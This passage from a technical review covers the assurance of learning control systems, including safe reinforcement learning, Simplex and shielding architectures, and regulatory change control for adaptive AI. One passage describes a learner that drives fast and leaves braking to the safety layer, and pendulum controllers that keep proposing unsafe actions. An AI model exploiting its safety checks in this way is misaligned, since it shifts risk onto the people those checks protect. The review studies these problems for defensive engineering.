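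The larger difficulty is that the margin may be wrong. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar results. If the model's inputs are speed and load, thousands of stops on a dry floor will make the margin very narrow, and the first stop on an oil spill will fall far outside it. The margin can account for the spill only if the vehicle can sense it and the model includes it as an input.

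When no available control meets the condition, the 2026 algorithm relaxes it by adding a penalized slack term. This ensures that the algorithm always has a control to apply, but *V* may rise. A safety case would need to cover how often this happens and what follows. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) handles the same problem by trying controls until a safe one becomes available again. It proves that this happens with high probability before the system leaves the safe set, provided sampling is fast enough. Applying the method to real systems is still future work.

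The safe region and the model also depend on each other. A vehicle that never goes near wet floors gets no data about them, so its model gives it no reason to go there. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) rejects the traditional view that learning the model and expanding the safe region are separate tasks.

### Accepting only policies that are no worse

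High-confidence policy improvement keeps the current policy until past data show, with stated confidence, that a new one is no worse. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines a policy π as an improvement on a baseline π<sub>b</sub> if its expected return is at least as high in every state. Methods usually prove something weaker, that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy is worse by no more than a small amount ζ. (This δ is a chance of error, unrelated to the δ in CPO's bound.)

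The data come from the old policy, which makes the new one difficult to evaluate. One remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded journeys that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old policy's average is known, and the new policy's average is 0.02 higher. With every weight equal to 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple worst-case bound, requires about 3,700 journeys to show with 95% confidence that the new policy is no worse. But if the new policy can be 10% more likely than the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 50 steps, a journey's weight can reach 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. The number of journeys required grows with the square of the maximum weight, to about 50 million. Sharper bounds require fewer journeys, but large changes to a policy remain hard to approve from old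 data.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) avoids some of this difficulty by limiting where the new policy may differ from the old one. If a state and action appear together in the data fewer than a set number of times, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy. With a threshold of 100, a vehicle that has swerved near a blocked aisle only 12 times must keep the same probability of swerving there, however well those 12 attempts turned out. The soft version replaces the threshold with a budget, so the policy can change a little where data are scarce and more where they are plentiful. Both versions require the old policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from data, which would be necessary if the old policy were a human driver.

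This is the RL method most like a release test in conventional change control, where engineers replace the approved version only if a proposed version passes a comparison with it. Both produce a record of what changed and why somebody accepted it. They also work in batches, so they suit periodic retraining better than learning at every timestep.

These methods compare average return, whereas an ordinary release test checks each safety requirement. With a penalty of 50 for each collision, the shortcut averages 9.5 and the long route 9, so given enough data, a test based on average return would approve a switch to the shortcut. Engineers should test the collision rate separately and require that it not rise.

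They should also compare each new version with the same approved baseline. If each weekly version may be 0.02 worse than the previous one, performance can fall by more than 1 point in a year. Comparing with a fixed baseline limits the total loss to 0.02, as long as the baseline's record still describes current conditions.

### When conditions keep changing

Theory sets a limit on what any learner can achieve in a changing environment. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy, chosen in hindsight, that satisfies the constraints on average. In a stable environment, good algorithms can hold the growth of both total regret and total constraint violation to roughly √*T* over *T* episodes. Ignoring constants, that means about 100 units of violation in 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in a million. Total violation keeps rising even as the rate per episode falls towards zero.

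If the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation per episode both fall to zero. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to Mannor and colleagues (2009) and presents algorithms whose guarantees weaken gradually as the environment changes more. They achieve regret and violation of about √*T* + *C*, where *C* measures how far rewards and costs depart from a fixed environment, added up over all *T* episodes. A few spills add little to *C*. If conditions depart by a similar amount in every episode, *C* grows as fast as *T*, and violation per episode may never fall.

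Stradi and colleagues also don't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, although some earlier bounds did. They point out that avoiding one collision doesn't repair the damage from an earlier crash.

### Forgetting how to be safe

Catastrophic forgetting can erase safe behaviour in an RL system, because most networks lack ART's separate categories. A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective:

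(λ ÷ 2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ\*<sub>i</sub>)².

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a network weight, θ\*<sub>i</sub> is its value after the earlier task, *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates the weight's importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC discourages changes to important weights but does not prevent them.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, tested both safety and forgetting in simulated running robots. The robots had a speed limit, and legs were removed or restored every million timesteps. When the two-legged robot was intact, an ordinary RL algorithm with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) accumulated a safety cost of about 25,000, against 787 for constrained policy optimization (CPO), a safe RL method. But when that condition returned, CPO lost 47% of its earlier reward on average, while EWC lost 26%. Safe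 EWC, which adds to EWC a penalty of five times the cost, had a cost of 680 and lost 20%. They chose the factor of five by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, which gives the two equal weight. A safety engineer would want a value based on the hazard.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study that compared eight algorithms on three benchmarks, with five random seeds for each algorithm. It used the two-legged robot, a four-legged one, and a robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. For the running robots, each timestep above the speed limit adds 1 to the recorded cost. The table shows the total recorded cost divided by the number of visits to each task, which is useful for comparing methods but is not a violation rate.

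| Method | Two-legged robot: cost | Two-legged robot: forgetting | Four-legged robot: cost | Arm: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, an ordinary RL algorithm | 7,368 | 0.242 | 9,181 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 11,062 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 886 | 85% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 831 | 0.284 | 1,010 | 12% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 312 | 14% |

Safe EWC has the lowest cost for both running robots, but the evidence that it beats CPO on the two-legged one is weak because its standard deviation there was 452, larger than the mean.

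A good safety result can also mean that a robot has learned very little. Safe EWC kept the mug fairly safe but completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, and an arm that barely moves is unlikely to spill coffee. A method that replays old experience scored well on safety with the two-legged robot largely because the robot ran slowly. Safety results should therefore appear alongside a measure of task performance.

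When the arm moved from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost jumped, even though the rule about the mug hadn't changed. It jumped again when the arm returned to the button task. A vehicle might similarly need to relearn to keep its distance from people whenever it moves to another part of the warehouse. Average cost over a whole training sequence can hide these spikes, so engineers should report the cost during the worst period after each change.

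Coursey and colleagues also tried making weights associated with past violations easier to change. This barely reduced the cost on the two-legged robot, to 6,294, and the cost on the four-legged robot was slightly higher than with plain EWC. Evidently, getting a network to drop unsafe behaviour doesn't teach it what to do instead.

Both studies assume that the algorithm is told when a task changes and that occasional violations are acceptable. Neither assumption suits a vehicle that must avoid people and gets no warning when the floor is wet.

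### Updates that provably preserve old behaviour

Anisimov and colleagues replace EWC's penalty with a hard limit on each network weight. They start with a policy that is safe on the original task and a list of which actions are unsafe in which states. They then compute a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the policy chooses only safe actions on that task. After each later update, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range.

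Suppose three of four actions are safe, and the policy gives them a combined probability of more than 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe action has one below 25%, so a system that always takes the most probable action takes a safe one. To prove safety, Anisimov and colleagues verify a condition of this kind for all the permitted weights and every state that has an unsafe action.

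SafeAdapt was tested on small grid worlds with ten random seeds. In one, the system had to learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and then to cross a second lake with the holes in different places. After this second round of training, 10% of runs were still safe on the original lake with ordinary retraining, 60% with EWC, and 100% with SafeAdapt. All three methods always reached the goal on the new lake.

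This is close to the proof that would make online learning easier to assure, because it shows in advance that no update can spoil the old behaviour. But it covers only the old task. On the new lake, the system still finds the holes by trial and error.

The method also needs a finite list of states, a correct list of unsafe actions and at least one safe action in every state. A vehicle that comes round a shelf too fast may have no safe action left. Engineers would have to list as unsafe the earlier actions that lead to such states, which requires knowing how the vehicle brakes.

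### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, describe this as a gradual loss of the ability to adapt to new tasks, until a trained network learns much worse than a fresh one. A warehouse vehicle with this problem might pass every test on the old floor and then fail to adjust to a new one. If its safety case relies on adaptation, engineers need to test both how it behaves now and whether it can still learn.

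Wang and colleagues eliminated plasticity loss in several tasks by storing past experience and processing it with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their tasks included predicting the value of a policy but not choosing actions. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained policies to choose actions in three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, especially when observations were noisy. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was instability in the learner's estimates of future reward.

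One of these methods resets part of the network so that it can learn afresh. This may be harmless during development, but a reset in service could erase safe behaviour along with the rigidity it is meant to remove. Engineers should treat the network after each reset as a new version and test it before it controls the vehicle.

### Constraints that go out of date

A policy that still satisfies its original constraint can also be unsafe if the constraint no longer suits the conditions, like the vehicle's 2.5-metre rule on a wet floor. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes keeping the goal fixed, such as avoiding collisions, while adjusting the constraints that implement it.

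His system, LILAC+, estimates current conditions, predicts how they will change and tightens the constraints in three ways. It requires larger gaps when it predicts denser traffic. It becomes more cautious when conditions seem likely to change faster than it can adapt, judging its ability to adapt by the largest recent change it recovered from without emergency measures. It also divides the remaining allowance for harm among the remaining steps, with less for each step when the predicted risk is high.

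Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The results below are means over 30 runs from ten random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Most of the improvement came from adding fixed constraints. Compared with these, LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations and earned 8% less reward. It also kept slightly less clearance, which suggests that its caution was better timed rather than greater throughout. But LILAC+ was not compared with stronger safe RL methods or tighter fixed constraints.

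The test was also easier than real driving in one important respect, because the software that detects conditions read them partly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer from its sensors that other drivers had become aggressive or that the sensors themselves had become noisy. Tomashevskiy's guarantees depend on accurate detection and prediction, valid constraints, limited change and an available safe action. If the detector mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, LILAC+ may choose and enforce the wrong limit.

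## Can fixed safety software around the learner carry the safety claim?

A fixed safety layer is conventional, non-learning software or hardware that checks, limits or overrides what a learning component does. It can carry the safety claim for hazards that simple sensors can detect and a simple action can prevent, which leaves the learner inside it free to change. Wilkinson and colleagues called for architectural constraints of this kind in adaptive aircraft systems. Unlike the constraints in safe RL algorithms, a fixed layer doesn't depend on how well the learning goes. However, its assumptions about the world, such as how well a vehicle brakes, can become false even if the layer itself hasn't changed.

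### Safe AI and safe use of AI

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, makes a strong case for not relying on the learner for safety. It argues that people usually want AI for other reasons, such as a car that drives more smoothly or a plant that runs better, and that conventional equipment can often keep the system safe. In one example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control, while radar or lidar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI performs badly, the car brakes more often than it should. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

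They think that requiring the AI itself to be safe wastes much of its value. Testing alone can't provide enough evidence for a highly critical function, so engineers have to choose a simpler kind of AI or restrict what it does. If the safety argument treats the AI as a black box, engineers can use the most capable network available, and the argument stays the same whether or not the network keeps learning.

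How much they have to prove depends on the existing system. Some plants, including nuclear power stations, have a safety function that is separate from the control system. Winther and Fredriksen would add the AI next to the old controller, with a monitor that decides in every control cycle which of the two is in charge. For safety, engineers then only have to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function. In other systems the old controller is itself responsible for safety, and engineers have to show that:

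- the monitor detects when the system leaves its permitted bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe;
- the old controller can avoid an unsafe state once it takes over;
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail at this.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer a separate safety function but think the other design can work if the system changes slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

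The AI's mistakes affect safety as well as reliability, because the accident rate depends on how often the safety function has to act. Suppose the safety function fails once in 1,000 demands. With one demand a year, it fails about once in 1,000 years. If a learner starts to trigger it every day, it fails about once in 1,000 days, or less than three years, even though the function itself has not changed. The monitor is supposed to keep such demands rare, so it contributes to safety even where a separate safety function exists. The safety case should therefore limit the demand rate, and somebody should check the rate in service.

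### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a well-known design in which a trusted controller must be able to take over from an untrusted one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade software safely while a plant is running. Many plants kept outdated computers because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. Running the same program on three computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the old one even when the new version has a bug.

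Simplex instead uses controllers that may give different outputs, as long as each can meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that control could only get better.

The advanced controller can be a neural network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows it to be adaptive and requires no guarantees from it.

 

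Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a version for such networks, which works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module works out where that action could take the system by the next time step.
3. If the verified backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead. The states from which the backup can do this form its recoverable region.
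4. If the action would leave that region, the module rejects it and the backup takes over.
5. The advanced controller regains control once the system is well inside the region, or once a simulation shows that it wouldn't trigger another switch soon.

In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stayed in control for good, so a single bad action ended the mission.

If a vehicle's backup is to brake as hard as it can, the vehicle is in the recoverable region when its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The braking distance is *v*² ÷ (2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the braking rate. The formula contains nothing about the learner, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the learner changes. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) contrasts this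 kind of online check with verifying the policy itself, which engineers would have to do again after every update.

The learner must also be unable to disable the safety software. Sha and colleagues suggest giving that software higher priority, so that a runaway program can't use up its processor time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the neural network in one virtual machine and the monitor, backup controller and motor commands in another, on the same chip. They tested this on a pendulum and a small rover. They warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and that engineers have to allow for the communication delay between the virtual machines.

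A safety layer can also lead the learner to keep proposing unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers with two RL algorithms, for a million time steps each. In one version, a safe action replaced every unrecoverable one, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner received a penalty for its own unrecoverable action. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action every time, and those trained with penalties never did. If a layer corrects a learner's mistakes without penalizing them, the learner may keep making them, and the layer will have to intervene far more often than its designers expected.

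### Shielding

A Simplex backup replaces the advanced controller, whereas a shield can leave it in charge and reject or modify only its unsafe actions, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that keep an RL system safe with high probability. Software computes such a shield from a Markov decision process, working backwards from the unsafe states:

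*S*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *S*<sub>h−1</sub>(*s*′, *a*′).

*S*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the chance of staying safe for *h* steps after taking action *a* in state *s*. The sum covers every possible next state *s*′, and the maximum corresponds to the system then taking the safest available action *a*′. Unsafe states count as 0. The shield allows an action only if *S*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) is high enough.

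Suppose the warehouse vehicle approaches a corner, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody is standing behind the shelf. If the vehicle keeps its speed and somebody is there, even the best braking avoids a collision only 80% of the time. Keeping its speed is therefore safe with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If it slows down, it can always stop in time. A shield that requires at least a 99% probability of safety therefore makes the vehicle slow down before it reaches the corner.

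Small risks can still add up. If a shield checks only the risk up to the next corner and allows 1% there, the chance of a collision over 50 corners can reach about 39%. Checking further ahead helps, but a shield that does not count the risk already taken can keep allowing more.

### Shields that learn

Engineers seldom know the transition probabilities exactly. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the RL system learns. They assume that engineers know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. The software counts how often each transition occurs, calculates a range for each probability and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

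If an action's estimated chance of causing harm is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. More data would narrow the range, but by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one probability to within a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 attempts at the same action in the same state.

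A robust shield can also prevent the system from collecting those data, because it blocks actions with uncertain effects as well as actions with known risks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the system choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second would take an unshielded step every two seconds on average. That rate may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is not acceptable near people.

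Their experiments, each repeated 100 times, also show that safety depends heavily on the settings. In one environment, the system chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk that builds up over 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, and in 0.0% when it looked 100 or more steps ahead. More frequent updates didn't reliably help. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe 12.9% of the time with updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% with updates every 2,000. In a task near a gravity well, the rates were 0.0% with updates every 250 episodes and 8.2% with updates every 2,000.

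Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in hidden conditions such as friction. Its shield infers the current conditions from recent movements, predicts where each action will lead and adds a margin based on its recent prediction errors. The shield had fewer safety violations than the methods the researchers compared it with, but the theoretical bound applies to the average rate of harm, not to each journey.

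*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a model from samples, builds a shield that is correct with a stated confidence, and only then trains the policy. This order is easier to assure because engineers could freeze the shield and assess it as one version, though they would still need a safe way to collect the samples. A shield that keeps learning is itself an adaptive system and needs its own safety argument.

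### An aircraft and a cooling plant

NASA's F-15 flights tested adaptive control in a situation where a trusted backup may not exist. According to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, the second-generation design added learning neural networks to a conventional control law. The networks reduced the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended responses without identifying the cause of the difference. In 2006 NASA let the networks learn in flight while software simulated failures. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes one test that simulated a stabilator, a movable tail surface, frozen in place. NASA had planned the tests for a limited range of flight conditions.

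*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the networks showed potential when the simulated damage made the aircraft unstable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot and the aircraft keep overcorrecting each other. NASA then tested improved versions on the same aircraft.

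Engineers can't switch off real damage in flight as they can a simulated failure. A conventional backup verified for an intact aircraft may not work on a damaged one, which is when the adaptive controller is most needed. The fixed layer therefore can't support the whole safety claim unless engineers have also verified the backup for that damage.

Cooling a data centre suits a fixed layer much better, because temperatures change fairly slowly and the old controller still works. In 2016 Google reported that recommendations from DeepMind's neural networks had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40%. In 2018 it described a system that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors and chose the actions that it predicted would save the most energy within its limits. It checked these actions against the operators' safety constraints, and the local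 control system checked them again against its own. Operators could switch back to the conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. The savings still grew from 12% to about 30% within months.

Google and DeepMind later tried RL in commercial cooling systems with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, and in 2022 reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. These figures don't measure safety. A safety case would need data on how often the constraints blocked an action and whether the fallback worked whenever it was needed.

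### When the floor gets wet

Suppose a faster, outdoor version of the warehouse vehicle travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to respond. It covers 1 metre before it starts braking and 10 metres while braking, so the layer must act when a person is 11 metres away. On wet ground that halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 21 metres. If the layer still acts at 11 metres, the vehicle hits the person at about 7 m/s, even though the layer worked as engineers had verified.

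If the learner adapts and starts braking 21 metres away, people's safety depends on the learner, which nobody verified, and the safety case no longer explains why they are safe. The learner might also have learned to deliver more pallets by driving fast and leaving the braking to the safety layer, a strategy that works only while the floor is dry.

Engineers could set the layer to act at 21 metres in all conditions. This is simple, but on a dry floor the vehicle would brake almost twice as early as necessary. They could instead lower the speed limit to 7 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 10.5 metres on the wet floor, so the original 11 metres is enough in both conditions. If the site can accept slower deliveries, the lower limit is probably the best option, because it needs no new sensor and the calculation is easy to check.

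Another option is to switch between two approved limits depending on the state of the floor. The limits stay fixed, but the sensor used to select between them becomes part of the safety layer and needs the same standard of evidence as the rest of it. If the vehicle estimates the floor's condition from its braking performance, it can detect a spill only by braking on it.

Whichever option they choose, engineers should record the braking rate at every hard stop and compare it with the layer's assumed rate. If a few readings fall below that rate, they should reopen the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

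### Hazards that a simple check misses

A vehicle that collects pallets has to drive right up to them, so its safety layer can't simply stop it for any object within 11 metres. If the vehicle may approach pallets but not people, the layer has to tell them apart, which usually requires another neural network. Running several copies of that network may not help, because redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults that the copies share, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. The design proposed in that paper lets the learned and safety components cooperate more closely in perception, which may improve detection but also makes it harder to argue that the two are independent.

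Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for recognition. A vehicle that approaches every object at no more than 0.3 m/s can stop within 5 centimetres, even on the wet floor. Winther and Fredriksen similarly suggest keeping cars in their lanes with a cable in the road that sensors can follow. Such solutions suit a warehouse, where the owner controls the building, better than public roads.

Other hazards are hard to turn into rules. Krasowski notes that safety in traffic involves more than avoiding collisions, and that a loosely written rule may approve only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction. A series of actions can also be dangerous even when each one is within its limits, as can happen with pilot-induced oscillations. Engineers could add a check for oscillations, but only after identifying the hazard. Principle 4, on finding unintended hazardous behaviour, therefore still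 applies to the whole system, including the learner.

### Backups that are not safe

Full braking is a good backup for a single vehicle on a level floor, but a hard stop can tip a tall load or cause a rear-end collision. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on an artificial pancreas. Shutting off the insulin protects against an overdose, but a patient who depends on insulin can't go without it for long.

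An old controller with a good record may still be a poor backup, because that record comes from situations its own actions helped to create. A learner that drives faster may hand over control at speeds the old controller never reached, with less room to stop. Winther and Fredriksen accept that engineers must show the old controller is safe when it takes over only as danger approaches. To show this, they should test it from the edge of its recoverable region, with the worst loads and delays they intend to allow.

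### The cost in performance

A safety layer strict enough to carry the safety claim may remove much of the benefit of learning. In the gravity task from Brorholt and colleagues, the system earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. With a longer lookahead in the shield, the final policy was safer but earned less reward.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
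|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Much of this loss came from uncertainty about the model. With a 100-step lookahead, a shield that used the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, more than twice as much, at a similar level of safety (4.5% of episodes were unsafe). Better data could therefore recover some of the performance without weakening the safety requirement.

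Winther and Fredriksen propose reducing the loss by monitoring the state of the system instead of judging each AI output. The layer can then wait until the last safe moment to intervene, which lets the AI use strategies that a conventional rule would reject. This works for a cooling plant that takes minutes to warm up, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s has a metre less in which to stop for every tenth of a second the layer waits.

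Shielding can also help a system learn faster. Jansen and colleagues found that shielded systems needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes in their tests, which included the arcade game Pac-Man and service robots. Krasowski's RL systems with safety guarantees typically learned about as fast as, or faster than, systems that received safety information only through the reward. Safety restrictions are therefore more likely to reduce the finished policy's performance than to slow learning. For example, a vehicle may reach its goal later because it has to wait for someone to pass.

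## What changes in service do standards and regulators allow?

A fixed safety layer lets the learner change freely only where the layer can prevent the harm. If the safety claim depends partly on the learner, someone has to decide which changes to accept after approval. Aviation guidance covers only frozen models. Medical device regulators have traditionally reviewed each significant change before release. More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU have let developers describe certain changes in a predetermined change plan and make them later without a new approval.

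### Frozen models only

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning if the model is trained offline and frozen at approval. It excludes online learning. It also excludes reinforcement learning (RL), even if the finished policy never changes. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal provisions on trustworthy AI.

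SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been drafting a joint machine-learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The planned first version covers only supervised offline learning, a narrower scope than that of EASA's guidance. A frozen Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) network trained without labels would therefore fall within EASA's guidance but outside the joint standard. A frozen Fuzzy ARTMAP network, which learns from labels, could fall within both. A frozen RL policy would fall outside both.

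Developers following this approach train the model, choose a final version and test it on data they kept out of training. They record its exact parameters in the configuration baseline and install it with learning switched off. The evidence covers data quality, the training process and the tests of the frozen model. Developers must also check that the installed version behaves like the tested one, because converting a model to run on an aircraft's computer can change its outputs. If they improve the model, they need new evidence for the new version.

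Guidance that leaves out a technique does not ban it. An applicant can still propose another way to show safety, but has to persuade the authority without an accepted method to follow.

In advice to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is not the regulator's policy, NCC Group argues for a similar restriction at British nuclear sites. Developers of a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which NCC Group considers "likely to be infeasible in most cases". NCC Group therefore assumes, unless stated otherwise, that learning ends before deployment. The limit on the size of an ART category holds for every possible change, but it doesn't show that the system's behaviour is safe.

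ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a model away from the behaviour engineers tested. It also warns that a model which keeps learning from what it observes can give too much weight to common events and neglect rare, critical ones. For example, if someone steps in front of the warehouse vehicle on one trip in 1,000, the other 999 trips all give it evidence that it is fine to keep going. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

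TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements to comply with. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, which should give assessors firmer criteria.

### A new approval for each change

The FDA generally requires a new marketing submission if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer assesses the change. If a new submission is required, the manufacturer tests the new version, submits the evidence and waits for a decision. Otherwise, the manufacturer documents the change in its quality system and releases the update.

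The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar test to high-risk AI. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. British nuclear site licences also require operators to control modifications to their plant, classify them by safety significance and justify them accordingly.

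Approving each change works well for occasional updates, because a reviewer can compare two fixed versions. It works badly when updates are frequent. If a review takes three months, a developer who retrains every week will have about 13 newer versions by the time the first is approved.

When a system changes in tiny steps, each change may be too small to count as significant even if the combined effect is significant. Somebody therefore has to compare each version with the one originally approved, as with policy updates in RL.

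### The FDA's change plans

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that would normally need a new submission. The FDA first suggested such plans for AI in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The agency issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan has three parts:

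- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often updates will happen. It also states whether people or software will apply them, and whether every device will receive the same update.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

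The protocol has four components. The first, data management, covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data and keep test data away from training. The second, retraining, identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. The third is performance evaluation, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The fourth, update procedures, covers how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users and monitor the results.

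Performance evaluation includes comparing the new version with the most recent version and with the original device. The comparison with the original guards against gradual decline. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and must not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

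A plan should state how many times the manufacturer may retrain and test the system, or make the test stricter with each attempt, because each attempt is another chance for an unacceptable version to pass. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions, tested independently, will pass.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek seizure of the product or an injunction.

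Users also need to know what has changed. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a US law firm, labelling should summarise each implemented change and the evidence for it, and a new version or model needs a new unique device identifier. An investigator can use the identifier to work out which version a hospital was using when something went wrong.

### One change, worked through

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

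The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is known to be 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show with, say, 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 88%. The table gives approximate results for three possible tests.

| Real episodes in the test | Detected | Measured sensitivity | 95% lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
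| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88.4% | Pass |
| 1,000 | 890 | 89% | 87.4% | Fail |
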